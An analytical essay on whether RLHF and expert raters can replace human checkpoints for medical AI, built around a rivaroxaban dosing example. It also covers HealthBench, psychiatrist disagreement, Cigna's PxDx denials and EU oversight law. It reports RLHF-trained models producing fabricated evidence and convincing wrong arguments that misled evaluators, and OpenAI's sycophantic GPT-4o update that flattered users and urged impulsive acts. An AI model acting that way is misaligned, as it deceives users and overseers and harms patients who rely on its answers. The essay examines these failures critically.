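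A model that already knows the subject is largely protected from a biased reward. This is a good argument for those who think RLHF can replace reviewers, since models' average accuracy has risen greatly. When researchers generated several replies to a prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction.

One proposal is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. Someone must then tell the training system which beliefs are false, and most raters lack the knowledge to do this for a rivaroxaban dose. Biases can also be connected. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a finding that a model trained to exploit a reward model's bias toward long answers also became more sycophantic, and vice versa.

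Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. They trained one language model to answer questions about long passages, using two different reward models in separate runs, and another to write programs. They rewarded the programming model when its code passed two simple tests, to imitate how people check code in a hurry. Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Their approval rate was 6 to 14 percentage points higher for the outputs from after training, although those outputs were hardly more likely to be correct.

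| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators put in about as much effort after RLHF as before it. The trained question-answering model produced more convincing fabricated evidence and more coherent arguments for wrong answers. Some of the trained programming model's faulty code passed every test the evaluators wrote, while faulty code from before training usually failed the first test.

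Other researchers often cited this study as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in its code. In the question-answering task, the reward model was not given the passage, so it could only score how plausible an argument sounded. The language model received an extract too short to answer about 86–88% of the questions. Under these conditions, it could learn to be persuasive but not to answer correctly.

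Chandna and colleagues repaired the version with the general reward model by supplying the full passages and switching to a newer language model that could read them. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy in the original had stayed at about 50%. The researchers didn't repeat the human part of the study or repair the other two versions. Wen and colleagues reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, that training software commonly cuts texts short. They say they withheld the passage on purpose, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source.

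That is a fair description of many raters, but it makes the result much narrower than the paper's title suggests. The study still shows that people with the source in front of them and three minutes to read it will accept most wrong answers if the arguments are good enough, but it doesn't show that competent RLHF produces such arguments. In Wen and colleagues' control run, models trained on actual correctness became more accurate and misled people far less, which supports the critique.

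### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Better evidence for a harmful effect comes from a commercial product, with votes from users rather than hired raters. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

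OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the votes probably added to the sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

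OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy before release. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, and seemed to like it. None of the staff who spend time talking to each new model explicitly flagged sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style, but some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

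OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and a vague unease. It went with the numbers, which it now describes as the wrong call. The rollout started on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, so OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

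OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also said it could now block a launch if testers had the impression that a model's behaviour was a problem, even if A/B tests looked good.

The company called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not separate the effect of users' votes from the effects of the other changes. The episode is still hard to reconcile with the idea that optimisation does not exploit a reward's mistakes. Chandna and colleagues doubt the evidence from Wen and colleagues, but they accept that optimising for user feedback has led to misleading behaviour in real products. A dosing system that learned from doctors' thumbs-up votes would have the same weakness, because a doctor votes when the answer arrives and may not find out for days whether the patient bled.

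The episode also shows that human review can fail. People examined the model before its release and had doubts, but these changed nothing because the testers couldn't name the fault and the launch didn't depend on their approval. They were experts in model behavior, not clinicians, but a pharmacist who suspects a dose is wrong and can't say why could be ignored in the same way.

### One patient's dose

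If a developer fixed all of these problems, pharmacists would rate the doses, the reward model would judge close calls correctly, and training would not exploit flaws in the reward model. The resulting model would do well on most charts, which is easier to imagine now that models outscore physicians on some written tests. If better training cut wrong doses from 4% to 2%, patients would benefit as much as from a reviewer who caught half the errors and introduced no new ones. A hospital could reasonably care more about the number of wrong doses than about how it was reduced.

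RLHF could also reduce a system's errors while making the remaining ones harder to spot. The value of review would then depend on which errors remain. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, evaluators accepted about 30% of wrong programs before RLHF and 48% after. If a dosing system's error rate fell from 4% to 2%, but the share of errors its reviewer missed rose from 30% to 48%, the share of doses that were wrong and got past the reviewer would fall only from about 1.2% to 1.0%. Patients would still be better off, but by much less than the drop in the error rate suggests.

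Good training also can't supply facts about the patient. The 78-year-old's creatinine was 0.9 yesterday, and a model that doesn't receive that result can't use it, however many pharmacists rated its answers. Chandna and colleagues' experiment illustrates this. When they kept their newer language model but withheld the passages again, its accuracy after training stayed close to guesswork.

Hospitals can fix much of this by connecting the system to the full record. A model that reads every lab result may well notice more than a pharmacist who has only two minutes. But some facts never reach the record. The patient might be taking ibuprofen for a sore knee, which adds to the risk of bleeding and can harm his kidneys. A pharmacist could learn this by asking him, and so could an AI system that can question him. A well-connected system might therefore match or beat a reviewer on local facts, but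 mostly because it has access to the record and the patient rather than because of RLHF.

RLHF makes unsafe replies less likely, but it can't stop an unsafe action once the model has proposed it. If a model correctly withholds rivaroxaban from 99% of patients whose kidneys are getting worse, 10 in every 1,000 such patients still get an unsafe dose. The model could check its own proposal before acting, but the misunderstanding that produced the dose may also lead it to approve the dose.

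A hospital could add a separate safeguard without having a person review every dose. For example, its ordering software could hold any change to rivaroxaban if the patient's creatinine has changed since the day before. That rule would work regardless of what raters had preferred, because it isn't part of the trained model. But somebody would still have to decide what to do with the orders it holds.

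The same is true when the model refers a case to a human, as Doctronic's system does when it sends a renewal to a physician. RLHF could train a dosing system to refer the right patients, which would reduce the number of charts a pharmacist has to read. But a pharmacist would still have to review the referred cases, because those are the ones the model should not decide alone.

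## What changes when the raters are professionals

A pharmacist who reviews the cases a model refers to her protects one patient at a time. At 100 orders a day on 220 days a year, she would check 22,000 orders. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, from June 2026, reports that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. If one in 10,000 of them asked about a blood thinner, that would be 23,000 people. A criterion she wrote in an afternoon could then affect more people in a week than she sees in a year.

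That reach is the best argument for putting professionals into training and testing. Many of those people are at home with no pharmacist to ask, so the rater's knowledge can reach them only through the model. But if she gets a drug interaction wrong, the model may repeat the error to everyone who asks about it.

### Grading with a rubric

A rubric lets the pharmacist record why she preferred reply B in the rivaroxaban example, which her vote could not. A grader, usually another language model, decides whether a reply meets each criterion and adds up the points, including negative points for dangerous content. The score is:

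score = points earned ÷ positive points available

Here is a small rubric for the 78-year-old's chart. Reply A is the fluent one that recommends 15 mg. Reply B is the clumsy one that advises withholding the drug, in this case because the creatinine is rising. Reply C, a new one, mentions the rising creatinine and asks about his other drugs, but still recommends 15 mg.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
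|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out that creatinine is rising, so the clearance estimate is unreliable | +7 | 0 | +7 | +7 |
| Advises withholding rivaroxaban and repeating the blood test | +6 | 0 | +6 | 0 |
| Calculates clearance correctly | +3 | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Asks about other drugs that affect bleeding | +2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Is easy for a busy doctor to follow | +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Gives a dose without mentioning the rising creatinine | −8 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
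| **Score out of 20** | | **−3 (−15%)** | **13 (65%)** | **14 (70%)** |

Reply A, which won the vote nine to one, now loses badly to reply B. The result depends entirely on who wrote the rubric. If laypeople had written it and considered only arithmetic, other drugs and clarity, A would have earned 5 of the 7 points and B none.

Reply C exposes a mistake in the pharmacist's own rubric. It still recommends the unsafe dose, but it earns enough points on other criteria to beat the safe reply. She can fix this by changing the last criterion to "gives any dose before the repeat test", which cuts C to 6 points, or 30%. But she has to see a reply like C first, and she may not have imagined one when she wrote the rubric.

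### Turning scores into rewards

A developer can use rubric scores to test a finished model or to reward a model during training. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used them as rewards in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). A small language model with 7 billion parameters wrote 16 replies to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them against a rubric for that prompt. These grades replaced the scores of a reward model.

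Their basic formula divides by the sum of all the weights. To keep every weight positive, they rephrased the pitfalls as things a good reply avoids, so a reply loses credit for each one it fails to avoid. They also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, which worked best overall.

One of their published examples resembles the rivaroxaban case. A patient has dangerously acidic blood, and the standard formula gives a sodium bicarbonate dose of 780 milliequivalents. The reference answer recommends about 150 over the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric gives 5 points for the formula and 5 for the safe dose, but deducts only 1 for failing to mention the danger of overcorrection. A reply that applied the formula to the right patient data and recommended all 780 would still score about 32% under the rubric.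 Training would favour a safer reply if the model produced one, but if all 16 replies recommended the full dose, it would favour whichever presented it best.

Gunjal and colleagues wanted to see where the expertise matters, so they trained the small model in several ways and tested each version on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
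|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader's score from 1 to 10, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Grader's score after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Physicians' rubrics did about as well as rubrics that a model wrote from a good answer. When the model had no such answer, its rubrics did about four points worse. So a professional may not need to write every criterion by hand, since a model can extract many of them from an answer she has written or approved.

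Removing the pitfalls from the model-written rubrics made no difference to the score. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the models wrote poor ones, because anticipating the most common or critical failures often takes human intuition and domain expertise. If so, a pharmacist helping to write a rubric would spend her time better on dangerous mistakes than on what any good answer contains. The experiment is limited because the trained model was small and GPT-4o-mini graded it in both training and testing. Some of the gains may come from the model learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

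The method has since spread. *Rubrics as Rewards* appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2026, and newer work such as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) cites it. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, use feedback from subject-matter experts in training agents. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study that used automatic checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions, and found that the combination worked better than either alone. For a dosing system, a program could check the arithmetic and a rubric could cover whether the calculation applies to the patient.

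### Physicians against the models they grade

HealthBench is the best-known use of rubrics in medicine. OpenAI built it in 2025 with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains that each conversation has its own rubric, which may list facts to include or technical jargon to avoid.

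No team of physicians could apply those criteria to every new model, so GPT-4.1 does the grading. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI found GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other. That is a reasonable standard for a grader, but it covers only whether a reply meets a criterion, and even a perfect grader would not correct a bad criterion written by a physician.

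OpenAI also asked physicians to write replies themselves. Physicians who edited answers from September 2024 models improved them, while those who wrote without AI scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from OpenAI's newest models, o3 and GPT-4.1, outscored the physicians. OpenAI cautions that doctors don't normally answer medical questions in long chat messages, so the format may favour the models. Hospital pharmacists work mostly inside health systems, but Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Fierce Healthcare that the benchmark deals with situations outside them.

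In *HealthBench Professional*, Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) used tasks closer to clinical work and gave the physicians being compared with the models better conditions. They collected conversations between physicians and ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's version for health professionals, and at least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases. About a third of the examples came from physicians deliberately trying to make the models fail. For every task, a physician in the relevant specialty also wrote a reply, with web access and no time limit. These physicians had no AI help, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review of the study for clinicians.

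| Type of task | Specialist physicians | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation about a patient's care | 42.7 | about 51 | 51.0 |
| Writing and documentation | 32.1 | 34.6 | 64.1 |
| Medical research | 56.3 | 58.1 | 67.0 |
| All tasks | 43.7 | 48.1 | 59.0 |

The gap is largest in paperwork. A question about rivaroxaban would count as a consultation, a category in which the models led by about eight points. On difficult questions from physicians' ordinary work, ChatGPT for Clinicians and the specialists were statistically tied. The researchers had also chosen extra examples that were hard for recent OpenAI models, which should have put the models at a disadvantage.

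A score of 43.7 means that specialists earned under half the points on a checklist other physicians had written, not that they gave bad advice more than half the time. A specialist may leave out something a colleague would have included and still harm no one. Longer answers also have more chances to meet criteria, which OpenAI tried to correct for by deducting 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000.

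OpenAI built both tests, graded them with its own models and reported that its own models won. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* calls this an obvious methodological wrinkle, but adds that the benchmark and its data are open, so outsiders can check them. In a newer comparison from June 2026, OpenAI reported fewer failures from its model than from physicians across 3,500 responses, but Search Engine Journal notes that it had not published those results for outside review.

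These results weaken the idea that a licence guarantees a better answer than the model's. Physicians still have a role in training, since they wrote the criteria by which the models' answers were judged better. People can often describe what a good answer needs even when they can't write one on demand, particularly if several of them revise the criteria together.

Benchmark averages also hide rare failures. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, physicians tried it in 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of responses safe and accurate. The remaining 0.4% would be about 28 responses if physicians rated one response per conversation. At the same rate, a million conversations would produce 4,000 such responses, plus any errors the physicians missed.

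### When the professionals disagree

All of this assumes that professionals broadly agree on what a good answer is. They probably agree on whether to trust a clearance estimate when creatinine is rising. They agree much less in mental health, where OpenAI has made some of its heaviest use of clinicians.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists. More than 170 of them helped improve how ChatGPT responds to signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thinking and emotional dependence on the chatbot. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so small changes in the model's behaviour could affect many people in danger.

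Psychiatrists and psychologists then reviewed more than 1,800 responses from the new GPT-5 and older models. They found 39–52% fewer undesired responses from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The automated tests showed larger gains. For instance, on difficult conversations about psychosis and other severe symptoms, the share of responses that met OpenAI's written standards rose from 27% for the previous GPT-5 to 92% for the new one. The two comparisons used different older models and conversations, so the difference in results doesn't prove that the automated grader was too generous. But it is still a reason to keep clinicians reading the answers after a model has learned to satisfy their criteria.

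The clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable 71–77% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's contractors agreed when comparing responses. The clinicians' expertise didn't produce a consensus, though this doesn't make them worse raters, because their questions were harder.

Percentages like these also include agreement by luck. If two clinicians each call a random 75% of responses desirable, they will agree about 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). An agreement rate of 74% would then be only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

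Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of disagreement in detail in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses to invented mental health messages, 90 each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The psychiatrists didn't know which model had written each response. They scored each one from 1 to 5 on eight measures, including correctness, empathy and the severity of potential harm. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and discussing practice ratings.

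The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the responses rather than from the raters or error. By a common guideline, an ICC below 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists' reliability ranged from 0.087, for how clearly a response set out the AI's limits, to 0.295, for active listening. Across all eight qualities it was 0.269, meaning that only about 27% of the variation reflected real differences between the responses.

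Jafari and colleagues stress that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, although by their own figures it was slightly greater on responses that might reinforce hallucinations. On average, ratings of those responses lay 0.602 points from the group's mean, compared with 0.598 for responses that might support suicidal thinking and 0.566 for self-harm. The lowest figure was 0.461, for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant, but it is only 0.137 points on a five-point scale. The poor agreement in every category, including those where a bad response could kill someone, is more worrying.

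### What an average would mean

A developer's usual response to noisy ratings is to collect more and average them. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of k raters, where r is the reliability of one, is:

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.269, the average of three psychiatrists' ratings has a reliability of 0.525, matching the figure Jafari and colleagues report. Averaging the ratings of nine similar psychiatrists would pass 0.75, the threshold for excellent reliability. For the ratings of the AI's limits, passing it would take 32 psychiatrists. A developer with OpenAI's network could therefore get a stable number, but it would be harder to establish what that number measures.

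In the ratings of the AI's limits, for example, one psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. These included 163 of the 170 responses that Expert A scored as 4. In an interview afterwards, C reported giving high marks only when a response "reminded the user that they were AI" and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

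On the study's scale, a 4 means the response clearly states the AI's role, and a 2 means it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. When one psychiatrist gives a response a 4 and another gives it a 2, the average is a 3, which means a partial disclaimer with advice that is still slightly too directive. That description matches neither psychiatrist's judgment. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging is a policy choice, because it replaces two defensible clinical views with a compromise that neither of them chose.

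I find this persuasive for the scores on the AI's limits but less so for the study as a whole. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in strictness, which this kind of ICC counts against reliability. RLHF usually learns from comparisons between responses, where consistent differences in strictness cancel out. If Expert C scored every response one point lower than Expert A did, both would still prefer the same response. Comparisons wouldn't solve everything, because a psychiatrist who gives 92% of responses the same score has hardly any preferences to record. The raters also related the qualities differently. Scores for empathy and the AI's limits correlated at 0.901 for Expert B and 0.051 for Expert C.

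It's also hard to tell how much of the disagreement was principled. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so we don't know how often they would have contradicted themselves, as Ghafouri and colleagues' raters did. The psychiatrists explained their ratings in interviews afterward, and Wu's experiment with swapped choices showed how readily people justify a choice they never made. The 163 matching cases are stronger evidence of principled disagreement than the interviews, since carelessness wouldn't produce such a regular pattern.

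The paper's account of Expert C is also inconsistent about what the harm scores mean. In the main text, higher scores mean more harm, so C's average severity score of 4.73 fits a psychiatrist who saw serious danger in nearly every response. In the rating instructions, however, 5 means no foreseeable harm and 1 means likely death or irreversible harm. If C followed those instructions, C thought the responses were nearly harmless and objected mainly to the missing disclaimers. C would still disagree with A, but the disagreement would be much less alarming.

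Three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, can't represent their profession. Jafari and colleagues present the study as proof that such disagreement can occur and call for replication. It would be wrong to apply their figures to pharmacists. Expert B told them "There's no blood test for a good response", but a second blood test would do much to settle the argument about the man on rivaroxaban.

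Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion among raters would help much, because people who talk until they agree may be conforming rather than judging for themselves. They recommend that developers ask experts to state their clinical approach in advance, keep the ratings from each approach separate, and treat strong disagreement as a reason for caution or human review. That would keep the conflict visible in the data, although a case sent for human review may just get the view of whichever psychiatrist is on duty.

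Some conflicts may be easier to resolve by revising the response than by reconciling the ratings. A short reminder that the user is talking to an AI would meet Expert C's standard, and nothing Expert A said rules it out. Expert B, who worried that cold replies drive people away, might object to the wording. A developer could find out by showing all three a revised response and asking again, but the experts would need to be available after they submit their scores.

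### Paid by the task or embedded

An expert on a per-task contract completes the writing or rating tasks the developer sends and has no further role. An embedded professional can revise a criterion when the model learns to exploit it, see failures after release and, if the developer allows it, delay a launch. OpenAI's network falls somewhere between the two. Its clinicians worked on the mental health update over several months, and OpenAI lists their contributions as writing ideal responses, analysing model responses, rating their safety and giving high-level guidance, but doesn't list authority over a release.

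Some research on rubrics supports letting experts revise their criteria. Gunjal and colleagues found that one generic rubric for all prompts did worse than prompt-specific ones because it missed common failures. They also thought that good pitfall criteria depend on anticipating how a model will fail. A pharmacist who has seen reply C no longer has to anticipate that failure. The physicians who tried to make the models fail for *HealthBench Professional* could likewise see what went wrong before writing the rubric. A contract could also pay for revisions if it covered several rounds of work.

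There is less evidence about failures after release. Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* reports that OpenAI monitors health answers in real use for possible factual problems, and that the share with at least one flagged problem fell by 71% in two months. OpenAI's physicians also review a new response every few minutes, and their feedback becomes new criteria. But the 71% is OpenAI's own figure, and it doesn't separate the physicians' contribution from other changes to the model. It also leaves out errors the monitor can't detect.

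The best evidence on delaying a launch comes from the GPT-4o update, whose testers worked close to the product but had no power to delay its release. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models, so the clinicians' work now informs the tests before each release. Whether a poor result stops a launch still depends on who sets the passing score.

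None of these cases compares contracted and embedded experts directly. A developer could do so by asking one group of pharmacists to write rubrics once and another to revise theirs after each round of training. Other pharmacists, who didn't know which rubrics were used to train which model, could then count the unsafe doses each model recommended.

Embedding professionals also has drawbacks. A pharmacist on the developer's payroll may find it harder to object to a launch her colleagues have worked towards for months, and after a year she may judge answers much as they do. She also brings only her own view of good practice, without the range of views a panel would offer. If Expert C were the only psychiatrist with a standing role, the model would probably remind every user that it was an AI, whereas with Expert A it might rarely do so. Users couldn't tell that a hiring decision had caused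 the difference.

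## What counts as a human checkpoint

The clinicians who advised OpenAI helped shape how ChatGPT answers people in distress, but they didn't approve each answer before a user saw it, as a checkpoint requires. A company can technically meet that requirement by adding an "approve" button, so a useful definition must also cover what the reviewer is given to judge the answer.

### Five conditions

A review counts as a checkpoint only if the reviewer has:

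1. the competence to make the decision unaided and to recognise how the system tends to fail
2. information about the case itself, beyond the system's own summary
3. enough time to use that information
4. the authority to refuse without asking permission or risking a penalty
5. a practical way to stop the action before it takes effect

A similar list appears in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, which summarises a commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen. They argue that, besides being involved, a clinician needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. Information about the case should be listed separately from knowledge of the system, because a pharmacist who knows all of a dosing system's weaknesses could still approve 15 mg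 of rivaroxaban if her screen didn't show yesterday's creatinine.

Arithmetic can show whether a reviewer has enough time. If checking a dose against the chart takes three minutes and the hospital sends a pharmacist 300 orders in an eight-hour shift, she has only 96 seconds for each and has to skip something, however careful she is.

The five conditions describe what a reviewer has, not how well she uses it. A pharmacist with the full chart and plenty of time may still approve a bad dose. In that case, the checkpoint existed but failed. If she never had the chart, there was no checkpoint, even if she had been trained to concentrate harder.

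### In, on and over the loop

A person is "in the loop" if she approves each action before it happens. She is "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while she watches and can intervene. She is "over the loop" if she reviews the system's overall performance, such as its monthly error rate, and can change or withdraw the system. People don't use these terms consistently. As defined here, only a person in the loop provides a checkpoint.

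Checkpoints are not always the safest choice. An implanted defibrillator has to shock a failing heart within seconds, so nobody could approve each shock. Waiting can also be risky on a ward. While the proposal to cut the 78-year-old's rivaroxaban awaits approval, his old 20 mg order may still be active, and a nurse could give him that dose. The hospital therefore has to decide what happens to the existing treatment in the meantime.

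### Cigna's batch denials

In 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a physician with persistent bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay, saying in a letter signed by one of its doctors that the test was not "medically necessary". A 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found that that doctor had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

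She had used a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. A team under Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, had listed the tests and procedures that Cigna would accept for particular illnesses. When a claim didn't match the list, the software marked it for denial and sent it to a medical director, a doctor employed to review claims. Former employees said the medical directors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. One told the reporters it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Company documents showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

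That adds up to about 100 hours of doctors' time. At three minutes per claim, the same work would have taken 15,000 hours, or about 44 doctors working full time for two months.

As ProPublica describes the process, the doctors had licences and the formal power to refuse, but not the patient's file or the time to read it, so PxDx was not a checkpoint. It did include some professional judgment, because Muney's team had decided in advance which tests suited which illnesses, much as a pharmacist might write a rubric. But the list couldn't reflect van Terheyden's symptoms. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though he could hardly have shown one without a test. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

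Cigna would have had much less reason to use PxDx if it had reviewed the claims properly. Former executives said that denying a claim in the usual way, with a nurse and a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, which it expected would let it refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million. Reviewing those claims individually, even at $200 each, would have cost over $3.5 million.

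Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and that nobody is denied care because reviews take place after treatment. This is a reasonable objection to treating every PxDx denial as a critical decision, since a $350 bill is easier to reverse than a physical harm such as a haemorrhage. But appeals only help patients who file them, and Cigna expected just 5% of those denied to appeal.

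After the report, state insurance commissioners and federal lawmakers raised concerns, according to the Becker's article *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*. Patients also sued, and in its answer to their complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The label makes little difference here, because a doctor who hasn't opened the file can't check the decision, whether it came from a simple list or a neural network.

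The patients' health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that Cigna could not let software decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The court rejected Cigna's argument that its doctors did decide because they approved or denied the claims. It added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even provide oversight.

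The judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, so he had to assume the patients' allegations were true. No court has yet found that Cigna did what they allege. Three of the six patients lost their PxDx claims, at least for now, because they had no evidence against a Cigna medical officer's statement that the system had not handled their bills. Patients can't tell from a doctor's signature on a denial how the doctor reached the decision.

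Finding out takes years. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The patients had not yet asked to represent a wider class, and trial was set for November 30, 2027, more than four years after the lawsuit began. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

### Optional advice, permission requests and audits

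Suppose the dosing system only advises a physician, and nothing happens unless she writes an order. She then has the authority and the means to stop a bad dose. If she also has the chart and time to read it, this is a checkpoint. But her freedom to ignore the advice may be only nominal. If the hospital requires a written justification when she departs from the advice but not when she follows it, refusing takes more work than agreeing.

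Suppose a programmer uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs commands on his computer, and the agent pauses for permission before it deletes files. He is competent to review the requests, can take as long as he likes, and can stop a command by clicking "no". After approving forty harmless requests, he approves the forty-first without reading it and loses his backups. He had a checkpoint and it failed, though whoever designed it to interrupt him for so many harmless requests shares the blame. If the request had shown only a command whose effect he couldn't work out, it would not have counted as a checkpoint, because he would have lacked the information to judge it.

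An auditor who reads the complete files a month after the decisions were made is too late to act as a checkpoint, even if she understands each case better than anyone did at the time and has the power to suspend the system.

| Reviewer | Competence | Information | Time | Authority | Way to stop the action | Checkpoint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's doctor signing a batch | Yes | No | No | On paper | Yes | No |
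| Physician with optional advice | Yes | If she has the chart | Depends on workload | Yes, unless refusal carries a penalty | Yes | Usually |
| Programmer approving an agent's requests | Usually | Depends on what the request shows | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if he can understand the request |
| Auditor a month later | Yes | Yes | Yes | Over future cases | No | No |

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. *Article 14*, the Act's rule on human oversight (European Commission, consolidated July 2026), requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

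Most of Article 14 describes a person on the loop. A hospital could comply even if its dosing system changed prescriptions automatically, as long as a trained person could monitor and interrupt it. Under the explanatory recitals, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, overseers should also have training and authority. Article 14 doesn't require them to hold a professional licence, though other laws may.

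Article 14 names automation bias and requires developers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This requirement is modest, since medical students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment often followed wrong alerts despite a warning.

Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people with the necessary training and authority have verified it separately. Suppose each person wrongly accepts 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 4%. If the second person simply agrees with the first, the figure stays at 20%, so the benefit of a second person depends on separate verification. The recital, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to belong to the same organisation and one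 of them to be the system's operator, which makes independence harder.

EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. In those settings, a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and biometrics, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

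Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. This is an appeal rather than a checkpoint, and Article 22 doesn't specify the reviewer's qualifications.

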